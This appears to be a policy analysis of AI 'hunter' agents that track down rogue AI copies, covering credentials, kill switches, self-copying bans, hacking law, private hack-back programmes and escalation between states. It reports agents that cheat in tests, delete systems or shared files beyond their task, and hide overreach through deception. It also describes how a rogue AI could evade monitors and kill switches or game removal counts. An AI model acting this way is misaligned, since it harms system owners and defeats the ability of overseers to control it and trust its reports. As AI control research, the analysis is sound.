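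One failure Faisal describes involves a task similar to a hunter's. An agent had to free space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

If a hunter built on GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at the same rate as in Gray Swan's scenarios, it would cheat on about 88 of 11,000 alarms. One built on Gemini 4 Hydrogen would cheat on about 2,000. Real rates could be higher or lower, because Gray Swan designed the scenarios to test for cheating. A hunter might cheat by declaring a machine clean without checking it. If its operators measured success by the number of copies removed, it might delete legitimate programs and count those too.

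Agents have also gone beyond their tasks outside such tests. Bollinger and colleagues describe an Amazon coding agent that received a routine repair job in December 2025 and decided that the most efficient solution was to delete and rebuild the whole working system. The service was down for 13 hours. Of the complaints collected by Reward Hacking in the Wild, 17% involve destructive actions and 3% involve irreversible or critical harm. Those figures don't show how often agents do damage, since people rarely report an agent that behaved well.

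A more capable model won't necessarily obey its limits better. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute reports cheating in all its capability tests. The behaviour included attacks on unrelated systems, according to CyberScoop, and the rate did not depend on how capable the model was. The researchers blamed training methods instead. The low rates for the newest OpenAI models suggest that developers can reduce cheating.

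A hunter's own account is not enough to show that it stayed within its orders. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and 25 of them combined overreach with deception. Operators would need a record of everything the hunter does, kept on a system it can't alter.

### Credentials that expire

Model providers and security companies will shut down an authorised hunter if they cannot tell it from a rogue agent. A recognised organisation could give each hunter a digitally signed credential containing a unique identity and an expiry time. This is a stronger design than a password, which would work only until somebody leaked it. The hunter should shut itself down when its credential expires.

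Short-lived credentials limit the damage from theft. If thefts happen at random moments, a stolen one-day credential remains useful for 12 hours on average, and a one-hour credential for 30 minutes. But 1,000 hunters with one-hour credentials need 24,000 renewals a day, and an attacker who blocks the issuing server for an hour can stop them all. Reid and colleagues note that short lifetimes work badly for long-running agents, but that without them it is hard to tell everyone that a credential is no longer valid.

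They also point out that no widely trusted organisation issues credentials to agents. Websites solved a similar problem with Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues certificates automatically. The technical standards for agents exist, but nobody has built an equivalent service. A government or a large cloud company could start with a short list of organisations that run hunters, which would be much easier than identifying every agent on the internet.

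A credential shows who authorised a hunter, but not whether the hunter is behaving properly. A hijacked hunter keeps its valid credential, and a rogue AI that stole one could pass as an authorised hunter. Expiry of the credential also doesn't force a hunter to stop, because a damaged or disobedient copy can keep running on any machine that doesn't check credentials.

### Known servers, no self-copying and a kill switch

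Running hunters only on known servers makes their credentials harder to misuse, because a provider can reject valid credentials sent from anywhere else. It also keeps the hunters' models and keys off infected machines, where the target could steal them. However, a rogue copy can learn the servers' addresses and block them, or behave innocently whenever they connect.

A ban on self-copying removes exponential growth and most of the danger from copying errors. Defenders give up little by adopting it when the list of targets is short. With 1,000 hunters and 11,000 alarms, each hunter has only 11 machines to check. But telling an agent not to copy itself is weak protection if it has the means to do so. Its operators should withhold the weights and the ability to rent servers, and Reid and colleagues recommend hard limits on spending and on the number of agents. These limits have to apply to any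 helpers that a hunter starts, or it could multiply without technically copying itself.

A ban like this takes away some of the hunters' speed and reach, which is the conflict between control and effectiveness that worried Vermeer. The loss matters most against an AI that has already spread through private networks, because hunters on outside servers may be unable to enter them.

Vermeer also warned that a rogue AI might turn a kill switch against its pursuers. If a hunter stops when ordered to, the target may try to forge the order, although requiring a signature makes that difficult. The target can also block a genuine order, which leaves a misbehaving hunter running. Designers can avoid this by making the hunter stop whenever it loses contact with its operators, but then the target can disable it by cutting the connection. Stopping too easily is usually safer than failing to stop, because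 the hunter can delete things on other people's machines.

Hunters on their operators' own servers largely avoid this problem because the operators can switch them off. The operators can also add automatic limits that halt a hunter when it acts too often. Reid and colleagues recommend such circuit breakers but note that the thresholds are hard to set. A limit of 100 deletions an hour would stretch the removal of 990 copies over about ten hours. A rogue AI could also trip the limit by planting false signs on thousands of legitimate machines, and the operators would have to work out which alarms were real before restarting the hunt.

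## Permission, borders and escalation

People who send a hunter into someone else's computer may be committing a crime even if it removes only its target. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm that infected thousands of computers within a day, about a tenth of those then on the internet. He said he had wanted to expose weak security and had not meant to damage anything, but a jury convicted him. An appeals court upheld the verdict in 1991 because he had intended to enter the computers, even if he had not intended the harm.

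### What the law prohibits

Prosecutors charged Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), still the main US law against hacking. *Trump Admin Cyber Strategy Centers Private Sector in Offensive Cyber Operations* (Cooper, Chertoff and Pillay, 2026) describes its central prohibitions: accessing a computer without authorization, exceeding authorized access, and intentionally causing damage without authorization by sending a program or command. The law protects almost any device connected to the internet, and victims can sue even if prosecutors do nothing.

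A hunter on a stranger's machine would probably break both rules. It enters without permission and then deletes a program. The CFAA defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system, with no exception for programs the owner wants removed. A grateful owner might not sue and a prosecutor might not bring charges, but Cooper and colleagues advise companies not to rely on informal assurances from the federal government. Such assurances would not cover state or foreign law.

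Most American states have their own hacking laws. Britain has the Computer Misuse Act 1990, Germany's criminal code prohibits data espionage and computer sabotage, and China makes it a crime to invade a computer system. A hunter that followed a rogue AI across borders could break the law in each country it entered.

### What consent can cover

The simplest solution is to get permission beforehand. A cloud company owns the computers it rents out, and its terms usually let it suspend customers who misuse them. It could add a clause that lets an approved hunter inspect or pause a rented machine given specific evidence of a rogue copy. Customers would agree to this when they signed up. If a rogue AI had rented the machine under a false name, the cloud company might be the only party that could give meaningful consent.

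A clause in a cloud customer's contract that permits hunting would have to state exactly what the hunter may do. A hunter with permission to pause a program would exceed that permission if it went on to read the customer's email. Many customers also store other people's data and can't waive those people's privacy rights. Cloud companies could also sign agreements with each other so that a hunter could follow a copy from one provider to the next.

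Model providers don't need such a clause, because they can refuse an agent's requests without entering anyone else's computer.

Contracts don't help with home routers, a hospital's own servers or hosting companies that ignore complaints. Good worms were meant to reach machines like these. A rogue AI that knew which providers had signed up would also have a reason to move to one that hadn't.

### Can a law-abiding hunter do the job?

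A rogue AI can ignore these limits. The company behind a hunter can be fined, sued or prosecuted, so a hunter that faithfully serves the company has to stop where its permission ends, while its target can move to a computer the hunter isn't allowed to enter and hide there. Better alignment makes this problem worse because a more obedient hunter is more likely to stop at the limits of its permission.

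The law may not help against a rogue AI that has broken no laws. An agent that pays for a server with money it earned honestly has not hacked anyone. Police might have no crime to investigate, but the hosting company could still close the agent's account.

Governments can authorize entry to a computer when its owner has not. The CFAA exempts lawfully authorized investigative, protective and intelligence work by government agencies, and under Rule 41 a single judge let the FBI remove Qakbot from computers across the United States. The lack of owners' permission is therefore a much stronger argument against a private hunter than against one that police operate.

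A warrant from an American judge can't make an entry lawful in another country. Officers seeking a warrant also have to explain beforehand what they plan to do, while an AI hunter might work out its method only after reaching the machine. In its analysis *Private Sector Hackers*, the law firm Steptoe doubts that American courts have the speed and technical expertise to approve effective cyber operations.

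Emergency powers could be faster, and Japan has created something close to them. In May 2025 its parliament passed an active cyber defense law that lets police enter and disable servers behind serious cyberattacks, including servers abroad. The Self-Defense Forces can act against especially sophisticated and organised attacks from foreign sources. An independent commission must normally approve an operation in advance, but officers can notify it afterwards if there is no time. They must also consult the foreign minister before acting against a server abroad. These powers had to take effect within 18 months of the law's promulgation, by late November 2026.

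A specialist commission should be better than an ordinary court at judging a technical plan. But if an AI were spreading quickly, almost every operation would be urgent, and the commission would review most of them too late to prevent a mistake. Japanese approval also doesn't make entering a server legal in the country where the server is.

### American plans for private hackers

For years, American companies have asked for permission to hack back, that is, to enter someone else's computer to stop or undo an attack. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, first introduced in 2017 but never passed by Congress, would have given them a defense against prosecution for some measures. The legal publication Lawfare notes that the 2019 version covered any US company that suffered a cyberattack, so companies could have ended up targeting anyone from ordinary criminals to top state hackers.

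The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a presidential memorandum issued in August, lets vetted American companies, under government direction, break into the systems of foreign criminal groups to gather information or to disrupt and destroy them. A company proposes an operation, and one official from the Department of Justice and one from the Department of Homeland Security review it together. The company can't act until it has written approval.

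The two officials may not approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to count as a use of force under international law. The government can require a bond of at least $1 million, which a company forfeits if it breaks its contract. A company that finds it has gone beyond the approved operation, for example by hitting a computer in the United States, must stop and report it.

This programme would exclude most rogue AI because its targets must be foreign groups that commit cyber-enabled crime. An AI worm run by a foreign criminal gang would qualify because the gang is such a group. An agent that escaped from a laboratory in California would not be foreign and might not count as a group.

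The U.S. Senate's *Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act* might cover more cases. Governments once used letters of marque to let private ships raid their enemies, and the bill would revive them for hackers. The president could commission private hackers to act against any foreign "individual, group, or entity" on a public list of those responsible for cyberattacks on Americans. A lawyer could argue that a rogue AI is an entity, but it would still have to be foreign. Senator Mike Lee introduced the bill on 15 July, and Congressman Tim Burchett introduced a House version (Office of Senator Mike Lee, *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks*, 2026).

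Holders of a letter could use malware but could not knowingly target Americans. They would have to post a bond and keep a log for five years. Nobody could sue them in an American court for acts that their letter expressly authorized. Unlike the memorandum, the bill does not require the government to approve each operation.

The bill's rewards are also better suited to hunting thieves than rogue AI. The government could take up to 15% of the assets that hackers recovered and use the money for bounties. That gives hackers a reason to pursue criminals with full cryptocurrency wallets, but a lightweight agent on a free server may have nothing to seize. If the government instead paid for each copy removed, hunters would have a reason to exaggerate their counts or leave a few copies running to multiply.

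DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that by mid-October the administration had not yet settled how the memorandum's programme would pay companies or protect them.

### The case for and against private hunters

Supporters argue that companies have skills and resources that the government needs. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites estimates that cybercrime costs Americans over $20 billion a year. It argues that some large companies effectively have intelligence capabilities comparable to a state's. Microsoft already has a unit that dismantles criminal infrastructure by legal means. The case may be even stronger for rogue AI, because the company that built an escaped model probably understands it better than any government agency does.

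Cooper and colleagues list the usual objections to private operations. The government may be unable to control what companies do, and companies may harm innocent people whose computers an attacker is using. Criminals can plant false clues about who they are, and they have often recovered from police takedowns, so the operations might achieve little. A company that takes part could lose its insurance cover or become a target for a foreign government.

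*License to Hack*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, warns that AI agents are more likely to exceed what officials approved, which could cause a company to lose its bond or face lawsuits. A $1 million bond would be small compared with the damage from a long hospital outage.

Bailey (*The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, 2026) expects executives at companies that could operate at scale to avoid the programme because its legal and operational risks are so poorly defined. One uncertainty is whether the CFAA's exemption for government work protects private companies that agencies hire, which Cooper and colleagues say no court has decided. CSIS recommends that Congress give participants blanket legal protection at first and review it after a year.

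It makes more sense for private companies to analyse captured copies and build tools, while a public agency decides which machines to enter and answers for mistakes. This would use most of the companies' expertise without giving them a financial interest in finding more targets.

Approval also takes time. CSIS warns that it could take months of intelligence work to tell whether a criminal group is acting for a state, since some groups are funded or directed by a state and others act under pressure. The adaptive worm built by Guan and colleagues spread fast enough to double about 24 times in a month if it never ran out of machines.

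The memorandum reduces this delay by presuming a group is independent unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. It excludes only groups that are part of a foreign government or wholly under its direction. A company could therefore receive approval to attack hackers partly funded by a foreign government, and that government might treat the operation as an attack on itself.

### How a hunt could turn into a conflict

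A hunter could cause a similar dispute even if no state was protecting its target. Suppose country A traces a rogue AI to a data centre in country B, without knowing that the data centre also runs software for B's military. A sends a hunter that night. The hunter enters through a security hole, takes full control of the machine, copies its logs, deletes the rogue program and closes the hole.

In the morning, B's security staff find that someone using A's government servers has taken over a machine next to a military system. Files are missing, and the intruder has closed the security hole, as a spy might do to keep rivals out. The staff could have learned the reason for the intrusion from the rogue program, but the hunter has deleted it. B's officials have to assume A may have entered other machines too.

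B disconnects the data centre and breaks into A's servers to find out what A took. A's operators see their hunters fail one after another and can't tell whether B or the rogue AI is responsible. If it is B, B seems to be protecting the AI. A sends more hunters, and B treats them as a second attack. Meanwhile, copies of the AI elsewhere in B's networks keep spreading because both governments are busy with each other.

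A could have lowered the risk by pausing the program and leaving it in place as evidence. But a capable rogue AI might try to provoke this kind of conflict, for example by choosing servers close to military systems or planting signs that A was spying.

Damage can also spread far beyond the intended target. NotPetya, malware that Russian military intelligence released against Ukraine in 2017, disrupted companies around the world and caused billions of dollars in losses. An AI hunter that chooses its own route would be harder to predict. The most serious danger would be an accident involving the systems that control nuclear weapons. A government that suddenly lost part of its warning or communications network might suspect preparations for a first strike and have little time to find out what had happened.

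Cyberattacks have rarely led to armed conflict, and governments usually try to avoid it. In the example, A and B would be more likely to stop cooperating than to go to war. Losing that cooperation would still be serious, because A can't reliably clear B's networks without B's help.

### What RAND's players did

RAND's "Robot Insurgency" crisis exercise also tested how American officials might act when they didn't know who had attacked them. RAND ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, and published the results that October. According to Smith and colleagues, 50 people took part in total, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

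Each run had two turns. In the first, a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was behind them. In the second turn, a week later in the story, the players learned that the attackers were AI agents acting on their own. The agents had begun taking over factories, and their motives were unknown.

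The players' advice in the first turn depended heavily on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to preempt China elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired partner |
| Rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Essential partner |

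These plans were incompatible because the United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking it for close cooperation on network security. Wrongly blaming China could therefore lose the one partner the players considered vital against a rogue AI. The players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered.

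In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the rogue AI, but nobody was sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They asked for a way to counterattack, faster analysis of where an AI agent came from and whether its attack was an accident, and options to deter other countries from taking advantage of the crisis.

Every group wanted a back channel to China, set up before any crisis, and plans for rapid international cooperation. Players also suggested rules of engagement for autonomous systems. One group pointed out that the AI might have compromised ordinary telecommunications, so officials would need a separate, trusted way to talk.

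The exercise can't show how China would respond, because nobody played its government. But it shows that well-informed people can favor opposite policies when they don't know who attacked. In the example above, B's officials would face the same uncertainty about A's hunter.

### What countries could agree on beforehand

The easiest measure is for government A to warn government B before it sends a hunter into B's networks. Suppose that 5% of A's intrusions are attempts to remove a rogue AI and the rest are spying. If A gives notice before 90% of the removals and false notice before only 1% of the spying, a notice raises the chance that an intrusion is a genuine removal from 5% to 83%. But notice works only if governments rarely use it as cover for spying. If A gives false notice before 20% of its spying, the chance rises only to 19%.

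A warning also lets B do the removal itself, which would usually be better because B can get the owner's permission and knows what else runs on the machine. But B might refuse or delay, or the rogue AI might be reading B's messages.

Shared identifiers would let country B check who sent a hunter it had already found. Signed credentials could serve as these identifiers if both countries trusted the organisation that issued them. But learning that country A sent the hunter may itself alarm B. B would be more reassured if A also had to give it a complete record of what the hunter did.

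Countries could also agree on rules for cross-border removal. Country A would send its evidence to country B, where the rogue program is running, and B would have a fixed time to act. If B missed the deadline, A could pause the program but would have to preserve a copy, leave other data alone and stop if B objected. The PlugX operation is a partial precedent, since each country decided for itself whether to take part, but it was far too slow for a fast-spreading AI.

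The right deadline depends on how fast the AI spreads. If the number of copies doubles every 30 hours, roughly as it did for the worm Guan and colleagues built, a 24-hour deadline lets the population grow by about 74%. If it doubles every hour, one copy could become almost 17 million by the same deadline, if there are enough machines. Against an AI that fast, B would have to give permission before the outbreak. Allies might give each other permission in advance, but rivals such as the United States and China would probably accept only notice and a promise to clean up their own networks.
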